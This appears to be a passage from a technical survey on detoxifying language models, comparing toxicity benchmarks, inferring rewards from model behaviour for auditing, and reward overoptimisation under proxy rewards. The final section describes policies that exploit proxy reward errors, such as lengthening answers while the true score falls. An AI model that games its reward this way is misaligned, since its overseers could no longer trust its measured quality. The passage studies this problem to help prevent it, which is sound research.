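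"Old" refers to the original model, "new" to the model in training, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The factor β controls how far the model may move from the original. At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the polite text and halved that of the insult, the bracket is about 1.39 and the loss falls to 0.63.

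The loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms, so training can lower it by making the insult much less likely without making the polite text more likely. Some other text may then replace the insult.

The pairs usually come from human writers or a stronger model. Zhang and colleagues instead had each model produce its own pairs, in a method they call self-reflective detoxification (SRD). The model first generates text freely and picks out expressions it considers toxic, and the most frequent ones form a list. It then continues prompts from ToxiGen while a program compares each new word with the list. When a word matches, the model judges whether the sentence containing it is toxic and, if so, rewrites the sentence. The original and the rewrite become a training pair for DPO.

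Zhang and colleagues used 20,000 ToxiGen examples to build the pairs, held out another 4,000 for testing, and measured toxicity with Perspective. The toxic rate fell from 39.5% to 20.0% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from 37.1% to 13.7% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and from 33.7% to 8.0% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The starting rates are surprisingly high for models that had already been through safety training.

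The worst outputs were nearly as toxic after detoxification. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, toxic replies became about half as common, but the highest score on the test prompts fell only from 96.8% to 90.6%, and the average of the 50 highest scores fell from 90.0% to 78.5%.

SRD also did better than training on two existing collections of pairs. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's toxic rate was 8.0% with SRD, 16.3% with ParaDetox, whose rewrites come from people, and 17.2% with DetoxLLM, whose pairs come from ChatGPT. This comparison favours SRD, because its training pairs came from the same source as the test prompts. Zhang and colleagues ran a fairer comparison with CMD, another automatic way of making training pairs, by giving both methods the same 6,000 prompts. The toxic rate was 14.4% with CMD and 11.4% with SRD, a much smaller gap.

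### Editing weights and internal directions

A newer group of methods tries to find where a model represents toxicity and remove it there. At each layer, a model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If toxic and harmless sentences tend to differ along a few directions in that space, a developer can reduce toxicity by shrinking the model's activations along them. For a single direction v of length 1, the edit is

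*new activation = old activation − β × (the part of the activation that lies along v)*

With β at 1, the edit removes the part along v completely, and with β at 0.5 it removes half. The edit doesn't change anything at right angles to v, so researchers hope that such edits won't affect the model's other abilities.

Duan and colleagues began by showing that removing individual components is not enough to detoxify a model. They ranked by toxicity the vectors that a model's layers combine to produce their outputs, and switched off the top 500. Toxicity scores fell by only 0.04 on a small Qwen3 model and 0.08 on GPT-2 Medium, apparently because the remaining vectors could still combine into toxic output.

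GLOSS removes a set of directions from many layers at once. It compares the model's activations on 500 pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences and finds the directions along which the activations differ most between the two. It then checks which words each direction makes more likely, and removes from the weights the directions that promote words on a list of obscenities. After this one-off edit, the model runs at its normal speed.

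On the challenging prompts, with Detoxify scoring the first ten tokens of each continuation, GLOSS lowered Qwen3-14B's average toxicity score from 0.469 to 0.214 and Gemma 2-9B's from 0.424 to 0.228. As a control, Duan and colleagues removed the same number of random directions, and toxicity hardly changed, so the directions they found are specifically linked to toxic output. But the selection relies on a list of obscenities, so GLOSS may work better against swearing than against politely worded contempt.

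Self-Examination, a much simpler method that prompts a model to check its own output for harm, did about as well as GLOSS. Its average toxicity score on Qwen3-8B was 0.243, compared with 0.253 for GLOSS, and on Llama 3.1-8B the two were almost equal (0.248 and 0.245). GLOSS did slightly better on the multilingual prompts from PolygloToxicityPrompts. Editing the weights, as GLOSS does, still has an advantage for a model that anyone can download, because users can leave out a prompt much more easily than they can restore deleted directions.

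Singh and colleagues edit only the final layer's activations during generation. They had each model continue 2,000 toxic prompts, then removed one token at a time from the continuations to see which tokens raised the toxicity score. They then calculated which directions in the final layer most affected the model's probability of producing those tokens. Weakening these directions lowered the average Detoxify score on the challenging prompts from 50.4% to 31.4% for Mistral-7B and from 50.9% to 36.2% for GPT-J-6B. The 2,000 prompts come from the same collection as the challenging ones, so the test is fully held out only if the two sets do not overlap.

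On GPT-2 Medium, the edit barely lowered the score, from 54.3% to 53.9%. Singh and colleagues suggest that smaller models lack the capacity for this kind of control. That explanation is doubtful because ProFS (called DETOX in their paper), an earlier method that also removes toxic directions, lowered the same model's score to 24.5%. The edit may have had little effect because it changed only the last layer, or because of how they chose the directions.

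In *CausalDetox*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to select the attention heads that cause toxic text, because a direction that distinguishes toxic from harmless text does not necessarily cause the toxicity. Attention heads are the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. For each head, the method estimates the probability that its signal is both necessary and sufficient for toxicity, meaning that the text would be toxic with the signal and harmless without it.

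Wang and colleagues estimate the signal's effect from recorded activations, because nobody can observe the same text both with and without the signal. Their statistical model tries to account for influences the attention heads share, such as the topic of the prompt. They do not claim to have fully identified the causes, and they check their choice of heads by masking them. During generation, they shift the chosen heads' activations by the average difference between harmless and toxic versions of the same sentences. A second version of the method gives more weight to the example sentences most similar to the current text, since a threat and a sexist joke may need different corrections.

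CausalDetox was tested on ParaDetox and on sentences from two hate-speech collections that a language model had paraphrased into toxic and harmless pairs. It reduced toxicity by up to 5.34% more than the methods it was compared with. That was the largest advantage in several comparisons, so the typical one is smaller. Its more careful choice of components seems to improve modestly on existing steering methods.

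### Why these results cannot be ranked

The table gives one result for each of the five 2026 methods with published before-and-after figures above.

| Method | Model | Prompts | Judge and measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIDE | Llama 3.1-8B | Challenging subset | Perspective, toxicity probability over 3 continuations | 61.7% | 6.0% |
| GLOSS | Llama 3.1-8B | Challenging subset | Detoxify, average score | 42.7% | 24.5% |
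| Final-layer editing | Mistral-7B | Challenging subset | Detoxify, average score | 50.4% | 31.4% |
| HSPD | GPT2-XL | ToxiGen | Detoxify, toxicity probability over 25 continuations | 54% | 18% |
| SRD | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | ToxiGen | Perspective, toxic rate | 39.5% | 20.0% |

TIDE and GLOSS were tested on the same model and prompts, but their reported reductions in toxicity, 90% for TIDE and 43% for GLOSS, use different measures. The 90% is the reduction in the share of prompts with at least one continuation above a cut-off, and TIDE works by pushing continuations just below that cut-off. The TIDE paper also gives average scores, which are closer to what Duan and colleagues measured for GLOSS. On that measure, TIDE lowered Llama 3.1-8B's toxicity from 0.475 to 0.164, a reduction of 65%. Changing the measure removes about half of the apparent gap between the two methods.

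The remaining gap, 65% against 43%, could have several causes besides the methods. The TIDE figures are Perspective scores for 20-token continuations, while the GLOSS figures are Detoxify scores for 10-token continuations. TIDE could also use its judge while generating each continuation, whereas Duan and colleagues finished editing the weights before the test began. GLOSS might do better or worse than 43% under TIDE's conditions, but we can't tell which from the published figures.

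The same method can produce quite different results in two papers. Wu and colleagues found that DExperts reduced GPT-2 Large's expected maximum toxicity by 29%, from 0.192 to 0.136. In the TIDE paper, the reduction was 11%, from 0.591 to 0.527. The untreated model scored about three times as high in the second test as in the first, a larger difference than most treatments make. Differences in the prompts, temperature, number and length of continuations, and version of Perspective may all have contributed.

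A fair comparison would apply every method to the same model checkpoint, with the same held-out prompts, number of continuations, length and sampling settings. One fixed version of a toxicity classifier would score all the outputs in a single batch, and no method would have used that classifier for training, filtering or steering. If one method did need it, the others would need equal access, for instance through an output filter built on it.

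The methods should also get equal tuning effort and computing time. The TIDE paper reran the competing methods and rescored everything with the current version of Perspective, as Pozzobon and colleagues recommend. But it tuned TIDE's settings and ran most of the other methods with their defaults. TIDE also took about nine seconds per prompt on Llama 3.1-8B, compared with one second for RAD, so a fair test would let the faster methods use the extra time to generate more samples.

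Most of these methods have a strength setting, and turning it up usually lowers toxicity but makes the text less fluent. At its strongest setting, RAD brought GPT-2 Large's toxicity probability down to 0.5%, nearly as low as TIDE's 0.3%, but the text became far less natural. Evaluators therefore need to compare methods at similar levels of fluency or across their whole range of settings.

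## Learned rewards compared with oracle rewards

In the reinforcement learning described so far, the developer could score any text with the same classifier that defined success. This is rarely possible outside experiments. Developers mostly care about people's judgement, which they have to approximate with a reward learned from examples. Outside auditors have less information. Companies seldom publish the rewards they trained with, so auditors can only infer them from a model's behaviour. In both cases, it matters how much worse the learned reward is than the true one.

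Toxicity is a convenient subject for measuring this, because researchers can declare a public classifier to be the true reward and then pretend not to know it. A group at Imperial College London has done so in several papers, with roughly the same design each time:

1. Train a copy of a language model with the oracle reward.
2. Have the original and the trained copy continue the same prompts, which gives pairs of texts.
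3. Fit a new reward to the pairs, without using the oracle, so that the trained copy's texts score higher than the original's. This is inverse reinforcement learning.
4. Train a fresh copy of the original model with the inferred reward.
5. Compare the toxic rates of all three models on held-out prompts.

### The objective and the algorithm

Both training runs maximise the objective given earlier, the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the original model, and only the reward R differs. This KL-penalised objective has an exact solution, which Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, take as their starting point for inferring rewards. For each prompt,

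*trained probability of a text = original probability × exp(R ÷ β) ÷ Z*

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the earlier example, β was 0.1, the polite continuation scored −0.05 and the insult −0.70. The difference is 0.65, and exp(6.5) is about 665. If the original model found the two equally likely, a perfectly trained model would write the polite one 665 times for every insult.

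Real training only approaches this solution. The studies below use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which moves towards it in small steps. PPO samples a batch of continuations and estimates an advantage A for each, meaning how much better the result was than expected. It then adjusts the model to maximise

*the smaller of r × A and clip(r) × A*

where r is the new probability divided by the probability at the time of sampling, and clip(r) keeps that ratio within a narrow range, often 0.8 to 1.2. Once the model has made a good continuation 20% more likely, it gains nothing from going further until it has sampled a new batch. This prevents a few lucky samples from changing the model drastically. In practice, PPO does the calculation token by token.

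### Why behaviour does not determine the reward

Rearranging the solution gives a formula for the reward:

*R = β × log(trained probability ÷ original probability) + a constant for each prompt*

With a perfectly trained model and access to all its probabilities, an auditor could calculate the reward, except for its scale and the constant. But PPO doesn't reach the perfect solution, and the auditor sees only a sample of texts. Many different rewards fit such a sample, which is called non-identifiability. A reward that penalises insults, one that penalises swearwords and one that favours a bland tone might rank every observed pair the same way, yet produce different behaviour when used to train a new model.

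In a toy experiment, Joselowitz and colleagues trained a small model to complete sentences with pleasant adjectives. Before training, 151 of the 500 adjectives it produced were on a list of toxic ones. Afterwards none were, and 499 were on the approved list. However, the number of different approved adjectives fell from 50 to 31. A reward for only those 31 would explain the trained model's behaviour as well as the true reward, which covered the whole approved list.

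The ambiguity was also large with real comments. Joselowitz and colleagues repeated the inference with identical settings and tested how well the resulting rewards separated toxic from harmless comments. Depending on the run and its length, accuracy ranged from below 30% to above 80% for a model with 70 million parameters, and from about 30% to 70% for one with 410 million. On a balanced set of comments, 30% is worse than guessing, so some of these rewards would have encouraged toxicity. Good rewards appeared only after many attempts and in no consistent pattern. Researchers can use labelled comments to recognise a good reward for toxicity, but an auditor who didn't know a model's training goal would have no such labels.

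### A first comparison on two small models

For the full comparison, Joselowitz and colleagues used two Pythia models of those sizes, which had already had some training on helpful and harmless conversations. The oracle was a RoBERTa toxicity classifier. To infer a reward, they used a max-margin method, which looks for a reward that puts as much distance as possible between good and bad texts. If x is the reward of the non-toxic text minus the reward of the toxic one,

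*loss = −x when x is positive, and −2x when x is negative*

The loss is −1 when the non-toxic text scores one point higher and 2 when the toxic text does, so each point of difference counts twice as much when the ranking is wrong. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so it does not determine their overall level.

The paper first appeared in 2024, and a revised version with results from 15 seeds followed in 2025. The table gives both versions' toxicity probabilities on prompts from RealToxicityPrompts.

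| Model | Version | Before training | Oracle reward | Inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 2024 | 12.4% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-70M | 2025 | 12.4% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| Pythia-410M | 2024 | 23.7% | 23.5% | 24.7% |
| Pythia-410M | 2025 | 23.7% | 22.2% | 22.3% |

In the published results, both rewards roughly halved the smaller model's toxicity figure. The inferred reward was half a point better, but the oracle's figure changed by 2.6 points between versions, so this difference means little. The inferred reward seems to have done about as well as the oracle on this model.

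The larger model's result is much weaker evidence, even though the match looks closer. The oracle lowered that model's toxicity probability by only 1.5 points, so a reward that did nothing would also have ended up within 1.5 points of the oracle. The inferred reward achieved 93% of this very small improvement.

The quality of the inferred reward probably doesn't explain why toxicity fell less in the larger model. On test comments, the reward for the 410M model caught 95.2% of the toxic ones and correctly passed 74.0% of the harmless ones. The reward for the 70M model passed 99.2% of the harmless comments but caught only 50% of the toxic ones. Adding a mild insult to the end of a demand to stop editing a Wikipedia page changed its score only from 1.39 to 1.37, but raised the oracle's score from 1.28 to 4.13. Toxicity still fell more with this less accurate reward, presumably because it caught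 enough of what the 70M model tended to write.

### When the behaviour contains little to learn from

Joselowitz and colleagues also inferred rewards from models whose reinforcement learning had gone badly. The toxicity scores of these models' texts were nearly the same before and after training, so the pairs held almost no information about which texts the oracle would score higher. The resulting 70M reward scored nearly everything around 424. A polite notice about deleting a Wikipedia article scored 424.2, and an abusive comment about an article scored 425.7. The 70M reward classified every toxic test comment as harmless, and the corresponding 410M reward identified only 18.4% of them as toxic.

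Uniformly high scores would not matter by themselves, because adding a constant to every reward does not change the solution of the KL-penalised objective. But the differences between scores were mostly noise, and some rewarded abuse. Training with this poor reward raised the 70M model's toxicity.

Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, found the same dependence on informative pairs. They kept the number of pairs fixed and varied the share in which the original model's text was toxic and the trained model's was not. When such pairs were scarce, every method tested recovered the oracle less accurately. The accuracy of an inferred reward is therefore limited by how clearly training changed the model's behaviour. This is a drawback for auditing, because an auditor would particularly want to examine models whose training had gone wrong.

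The poor rewards came from models' behaviour, but the successful Pythia rewards may not have come from behaviour in the same sense. The published version describes fitting the successful rewards to 1,500 sentences from Jigsaw's rated comments, which stand in for the output of a perfectly trained model. It isn't clear that any trained model wrote those sentences. If none did, the successful rewards were close to ordinary toxicity classifiers trained on labelled comments. The results would then support the claim that a learned reward can replace an oracle, but not the claim that researchers can recover the reward by observing a model.

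### Inferring a range of rewards

Bou and colleagues (ICLR 2026) infer rewards from model output. They estimate how plausible each possible reward is instead of settling on one, which lets them measure the ambiguity.

They first trained six models, with between 70 million and about a billion parameters, using the classifier from s-nlp as the oracle. On a fixed set of high-risk prompts, 12% to 26% of the untreated models' continuations were toxic. Most of the fall came in the first 20 to 40 epochs of training, and by the end most models were at about 2% or less. This oracle clearly works, so matching it is a much harder test than matching the one for Pythia-410M. (Pythia-70M reached almost zero early but moved unusually far from its original behaviour, so Bou and colleagues read samples of its text to check that it was still coherent.)

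To infer a reward, they turn each continuation into a list of numbers φ by averaging the language model's internal representations of its tokens. The reward is a weighted sum of these numbers, and the task is to find the weights θ. They then need a rule that connects rewards to the observed pairs. They use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one text to another depends on the difference between their rewards:

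*P(trained model's text preferred) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−α × difference in reward))*

When α is 1, equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. The probability never reaches 0 or 100%, so a pair in which the trained model wrote the ruder text counts against a reward that penalizes rudeness but does not rule it out.

The inference starts from a prior, which treats every weight as probably close to zero. Bayes' theorem then gives the posterior, the plausibility of each set of weights after seeing the data:

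*posterior of θ ∝ prior of θ × P(first pair) × P(second pair) × …*

The wider the posterior, the more rewards still explain the pairs. The posterior has no simple formula, so Bou and colleagues approximate it with a separate bell curve for each weight. They split the pairs into five equal parts and update the posterior in five rounds, each starting from the previous round's result. The posterior narrowed in every round.

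### What the five rewards did in training

The last step was to train the original Llama-3.2-1B with PPO, using the average reward under the posterior. Averaged over five runs, the toxic rate on held-out prompts fell with the rewards from rounds 2 to 5 much as it did with the oracle reward. The average reward and the KL divergence also followed similar paths during training.

The round 1 reward failed. Training was unstable, the final toxic rate was higher than in the later rounds, and the model wrote the broken, off-topic text described earlier.

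The content of the pairs may be part of the explanation. Two working models wrote all the texts, so the pairs included few if any examples of broken text from which to learn how to score it. The reward also depends only on the continuation, not the prompt, so it cannot directly penalise leaving the topic. If the round 1 weights happened to give fragments a high score, PPO could learn to produce them, and the KL penalty was evidently too weak to prevent this. But later rewards did not lead to fragments, though they had the same form and came from the same kind of pairs, so the estimates must have improved in some way after round 1.

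Bou and colleagues print samples for the same two prompts in each round, and the samples from later rounds are fluent. One prompt is about a "social innovation" meant to help women get back at men. A continuation from round 2 turns this into praise for a charity that helps girls in India find jobs. It is polite and grammatical, but only loosely connected to the prompt. Two prompts are too few to show whether the text was as fluent and relevant as the oracle-trained model's, and a toxic rate doesn't measure either quality.

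### Whether less ambiguity explains the improvement

Bou and colleagues attribute the improvement to reduced ambiguity. However, each round also added another fifth of the data and 3,000 optimisation steps, so by the end of round 2 the reward had been trained on twice as many pairs and for twice as many steps as in round 1.

Additional pairs reduce ambiguity by ruling out wrong rewards, so the explanations based on more data and less ambiguity are compatible. Beigi and colleagues saw a similar effect with a different method. The rank correlation between their inferred and true rewards rose from 0.79 to 0.89 as the number of pairs grew from 5,000 to 50,000.

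If round 1 failed because 3,000 steps were too few to fit the weights properly, the extra steps might have been enough even with the same pairs.

Splitting the data into rounds cannot explain the gain on its own. In exact Bayesian inference, updating on five parts of the data in sequence gives the same posterior as updating on all of it at once. Any advantage of five rounds over a single fit must therefore come from the data, the number of steps or the approximation.

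Bou and colleagues did compare a single fit with five rounds on Llama-3.2-1B:

| Measure | Single fit | Five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 0.760 | 0.752 |
| AUC on single texts | 0.795 | 0.832 |
| Log-determinant of the posterior | −196 | −897 |

The log-determinant is the sum of the logarithms of the weights' variances, so a lower value means a narrower posterior. This model's internal representations have 2,048 dimensions. If the reward has one weight for each, the drop from −196 to −897 means that the variance of a typical weight fell by about 29%. Bou and colleagues do not state how much of the data the single fit used, so the comparison can't separate the effect of more pairs from that of more steps.

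PPO also used only the average of the posterior, so if round 2 trained a better model, it was because the average reward had improved. A narrower posterior often has a better average, but it can also narrow around the wrong reward. For example, if the trained model's texts were both politer and shorter than the original's, more pairs would narrow the posterior around a reward that favours both qualities, even if the oracle reward did not depend on length.

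A simple experiment could largely settle whether the original failure came from too few steps or too little data. The researchers could fit one reward to the first fifth of the pairs and another to all the pairs, each for 15,000 steps, then train a model with each reward. If the model trained with the first reward produced good text, the original failure was probably due to too few steps. If only the model trained with the second did, the extra data made the difference.

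The posterior's width may still be useful as a warning. Bou and colleagues found that uncertainty about a text's reward rose with the text's distance from the training data, with a correlation of 0.989. The correlation is this high partly because of how the method computes variance. Each weight's variance is multiplied by the square of the corresponding number in φ and the results are summed, so texts with unusually large numbers get a large variance almost automatically. In a more informative test, they inserted irrelevant keywords into some inputs, and the variance separated these from clean inputs with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88. The toxicity classifier's score was close to chance, as expected, because the keywords aren't toxic.

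### Predicting pairs and training a model

A pairwise accuracy of 0.75 means that the reward picked out the trained model's text in three pairs out of four. Many pairs have no clear winner, which may explain why the accuracy isn't higher even though the reward trains a model about as well as the oracle does. Suppose the original model's text is toxic in 26% of pairs and the trained model's text never is. A reward that detected toxicity perfectly and guessed in the remaining pairs would be right only 63% of the time.

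On that assumption, an accuracy of 0.75 requires more than detecting toxic text. The reward might be detecting finer degrees of rudeness, which would be useful. It might also be detecting stylistic patterns that the model picked up during training, which would raise the accuracy without making the reward a better measure of toxicity. Pairwise accuracy doesn't distinguish these possibilities. The single fit was slightly more accurate on pairs than the five rounds, but worse at scoring single texts, which is closer to how PPO uses a reward.

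The claim that the reward is well calibrated is hard to interpret. Bou and colleagues report a Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, of 0.053 for the pairs. But each wrongly ranked pair has a squared difference of at least 0.25, so with about a quarter of the pairs ranked wrongly, the score should be at least 0.062. The Brier score and the ranking error rate therefore can't describe the same set of probabilities. Bou and colleagues rescaled probabilities before measuring calibration, which may explain the mismatch.

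Beigi and colleagues give a general reason not to rely on such measures. An inferred reward can agree with the true one on average and still differ on the texts that most influence training. As PPO changes the model, the model soon produces texts unlike those in the original pairs.

Measures of a reward's quality can also disagree. Patel and colleagues used F1 for classification and a distance called STARC, which compares two rewards after removing differences in scale and level. STARC is 0 when the rewards are otherwise identical and 2 when they are exact opposites. One of their changes to a standard method raised its F1 from 0.760 to 0.802 but also increased its STARC distance from the oracle from 0.709 to 0.822. They describe this version as the closest match to the oracle, but their table shows otherwise. Neither measure alone would show which reward trains the less toxic model. Training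 a model with each reward tests this more directly but takes much more computation.

### Other comparisons

Patel and colleagues gave extra weight to "failures", the pairs that the inferred reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. Almost any sensible reward correctly ranks easy pairs, such as a string of slurs against a compliment, so these pairs rule out very few candidate rewards. The method adds a correction to the reward, trained only on the failures and with stricter requirements for separating the two texts in each pair. Training starts with the clearest errors and moves on to subtler ones.

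The comparison used 20,000 pairs for each model, again with s-nlp's classifier as the oracle. For SmolLM2-360M, the toxicity rate on held-out prompts was about 4% after training with the oracle, 6% with the failure-aware reward and 9% with a standard inferred reward.

These results are less favourable to inferred rewards than those of Bou and colleagues. The standard method left more than twice as much toxic output as the oracle did. The improved method closed more than half of that gap, but its toxic rate was still 6%, compared with 4% for the oracle. Even with 1,000 independent continuations from each model, the 95% interval for this difference would run from almost zero to about 4 percentage points, so the true difference could be negligible or quite large.

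The three papers differ in their models, how they represent text and how they infer the reward, so their figures don't show which method is better. The papers also share several authors and much of their design, so they aren't independent replications.

Beigi and colleagues, a different group, tested the same idea on a larger model, Llama-2-7B. Their oracles were five existing reward models, one for safety and the others mostly for general helpfulness and quality. They did not measure toxicity. To infer a reward, they trained a network to pick out one response from the trained model among four from the original model.

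They then trained a fresh copy with each inferred reward and had GPT-4 compare its responses with those of the oracle-trained model. A win rate of 50% would mean that GPT-4 favored neither model overall. The win rates for the five inferred rewards ranged from 45.8% to 49.2%, with 47.8% for the safety reward. The 95% interval included 50% for four of the five, but all five win rates were below 50%, so the inferred rewards are probably slightly worse than the oracle rewards.

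The oracle's own scores show the same pattern. The average was 2.15 for the original model, 4.55 after training with the oracle and 4.41 after training with the inferred reward, which achieved 94% of the oracle's improvement. The share for Pythia-410M was similar, at 93%, but training with the oracle improved that model less.

For comparison, fine-tuning the original model directly on the trained model's responses achieved 68% of the improvement, and training it on the pairs with DPO achieved 99%. The pairs evidently contained enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and DPO, which has no explicit reward, used it slightly better than retraining with the inferred reward did. Successful retraining therefore shows that an inferred reward is good enough to reproduce the behaviour, but not that it is the reward that caused it. An explicit reward has the advantage that an auditor can inspect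 it and apply it to new text.

### What "comparable" means in these studies

Bou and colleagues describe the toxicity reductions with inferred and oracle rewards as comparable. They show the toxic rates for the inferred rewards in a graph and set no margin for an equivalence test, so the claim rests on how close the curves are. Across five runs, the curves are close in rounds 2 to 5. This is good evidence that the inferred reward captured much of the oracle reward's effect, but it can't rule out a difference of about one percentage point, which would matter when the oracle-trained model's toxic rate is 2%.

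The comparison also treats the oracle classifier's labels as correct. This makes the test harder for the inferred reward in one respect, because the oracle-trained model learned directly from the classifier that defines success. But the inferred reward can also miss the same kinds of toxicity as the classifier. If the classifier doesn't detect polite contempt, the oracle reward won't penalize it. The original and trained models may then write it equally often, so the pairs wouldn't show that it is unwanted. Both rewards could lead to a toxic rate of 2% while leaving the same amount of contempt. Human ratings of the final models would show whether this had happened.

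The fresh copy in these experiments is also of the same model that supplied the pairs, and in the work of Bou and colleagues the reward uses that model's representations of text. A reward that relied on patterns specific to that model could succeed in these experiments but fail with another model. Training a different model with the inferred reward would be a stricter test of whether the reward captures toxicity in general.

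The models retrained for toxicity were small too, with between 70 million and about a billion parameters, far fewer than current chat models. Bou and colleagues also inferred a toxicity reward from Llama-3.1-8B, where pairwise accuracy rose from 0.752 to 0.773 and the AUC on single texts rose from 0.832 to 0.916. This suggests that larger models may make the inference easier, though these figures measure prediction and not the result of training with the reward.

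A classifier is probably an easier reward to recover than human judgement, because it always gives the same text the same score and another neural network can approximate its behaviour. People disagree with each other and consider context that a 20-token continuation leaves out. Replacing human judgement with a learned reward is therefore likely to cause a larger loss than these experiments suggest.

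## Why training against a reward can stop reducing toxicity

A reward that lowers toxicity early in training can stop doing so later. The policy learns to write whatever scores well. Once it has made the easy improvements, more of the remaining gain in score comes from text that the reward scores too highly. If training continues, the score keeps rising while the quality it was meant to measure gets worse. This is called reward overoptimisation. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

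### The rise and fall of the gold reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model has the same role as the toxicity oracle in the previous section, except that it reflects people's general preferences between responses. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller "proxy" models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict these labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked the gold model's scores for its responses.

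They did this with PPO, using no KL penalty in most runs, and with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n doesn't change the model's weights, but it shifts the distribution of its outputs by a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for n = 1,000.

If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score rises above its starting level by roughly

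*best-of-n: gain = d × (α − β × d)*

*reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β × log d)*

Here α and β are constants fitted to the results, with different values for each method. (This β is unrelated to the KL penalty factor in earlier formulas.) Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how fast the proxy's errors reduce that gain. The table gives values of the second formula for α = 1 and β = 0.5.

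| d | KL divergence | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.31 |
| 2.7 | 7.4 | 1.36 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.23 |
| 6 | 36 | 0.62 |
| 7.4 | 55 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 | −1.51 |

The gain peaks where log d equals α/β − 1, near d = 2.7, and falls to zero where log d equals α/β, near d = 7.4. Beyond that, the model is worse than it was before training. The proxy score rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the proxy would not see the decline.

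Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it then successfully predicted results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

Random error in the proxy explains only part of this pattern. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise of equal variance. A response that scores 2 points above average on the proxy will then be, on average, only 1 point above average on the gold reward, but the gold score still rises. For it to fall, the proxy has to get worse as the policy moves away from the proxy's training texts. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the proxy may reward length without limit, and the policy will keep lengthening its answers after people stop finding them better.

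### Larger reward models and more data

Training against a larger proxy raised the gold score further before it began to fall. Under reinforcement learning, β fell steadily as the proxy grew, while α hardly changed. In the worked example, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from d = 2.7 to d = 4.5 and raises the best gain from 1.36 to 1.79. The size of the policy mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion because it started with a higher gold score, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

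Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty, which the toxicity experiments rely on, made the gold score level off earlier but did not improve the score at any given KL divergence. Its effect was much like stopping training early. They caution that this result may depend on their settings.

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size predicted the labels barely better than chance, but beyond that point more data helped. Using four times as much data made a substantial difference to the gold score, whereas going over the same data four times instead of once made none. This gives some reason to think that the first round in Bou and colleagues' work failed because of too little data rather than too few steps, though they inferred their reward quite differently.

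Collecting new comparisons during training should also help. If a developer splits the run into k equal stages and trains a new proxy on new comparisons before each one, the formula predicts an extra gain of β × d × log k. In the worked example, it predicts that two stages would raise the gain at d = 2.7 from 1.36 to 2.30. These predictions assume that α and β stay the same from stage to stage, and the formula must break down when the stages become very short.

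Gao and colleagues found no neat formula for the effect of data. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. They treat the possible responses as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A set of M comparisons covers at most 2M responses, and the best of N draws from a bell curve lies only about σ × √(2 log N) above the average, so the comparisons can support only a limited gain. A limit K on the KL divergence restricts the gain in a similar way. Together,

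*largest possible gain ≈ σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(pM))*

where p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

The KL limit, K, should grow with the natural logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons justify raising K by about 2.3. Setting K higher than this risks overoptimisation, while setting it lower wastes some of the data.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with each proxy, for n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80% for a curve based on √M and 57% for a straight line. Over that range, M grows 500-fold but √(log M) grows by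 only 40%, so returns diminish very quickly.

The exact shape is less certain than the slow growth. For the smallest proxy, plain log M explained 99.0% of the variation, practically the same as the square root, and statistical tests favoured the square root only for the two larger proxies with error-free labels. The points also follow a smooth curve from 600 comparisons upwards, with no obvious threshold at 2,000. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted responses already generated by an unchanged model rather than training a policy, and they used no human labels. Their formula describes the height of the peak, so it does not replace the earlier formula for how far the gold score falls afterwards.

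### Ensembles and Bayesian reward models

Since the problem comes from texts that the proxy scores too highly, a developer can try to detect those texts and lower their scores. One way is to use an ensemble of separately trained reward models. If a text scores well only because of one model's error, the others will probably give it lower scores.

There are several ways to combine the scores. Suppose three models give a text 2, 2 and −1. The average is 1, and the most cautious choice is the lowest score, −1. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive both from a single formula,

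*cautious reward = −β × log(average of exp(−score ÷ β))*

where β is again the weight of the KL penalty. With β at 1, the text gets a reward of almost exactly zero. A very large β gives the average, and a β close to zero gives the lowest score. A third common rule, which subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average, is an approximation to the same formula.

A Bayesian reward model gets its uncertainty from one network. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, trained a proxy in the ordinary way and then estimated how far its weights could move while still fitting the data. This gives each text a variance as well as a score, and the variance tends to be larger for texts unlike the training data. The reward becomes

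*reward = score − k × variance*

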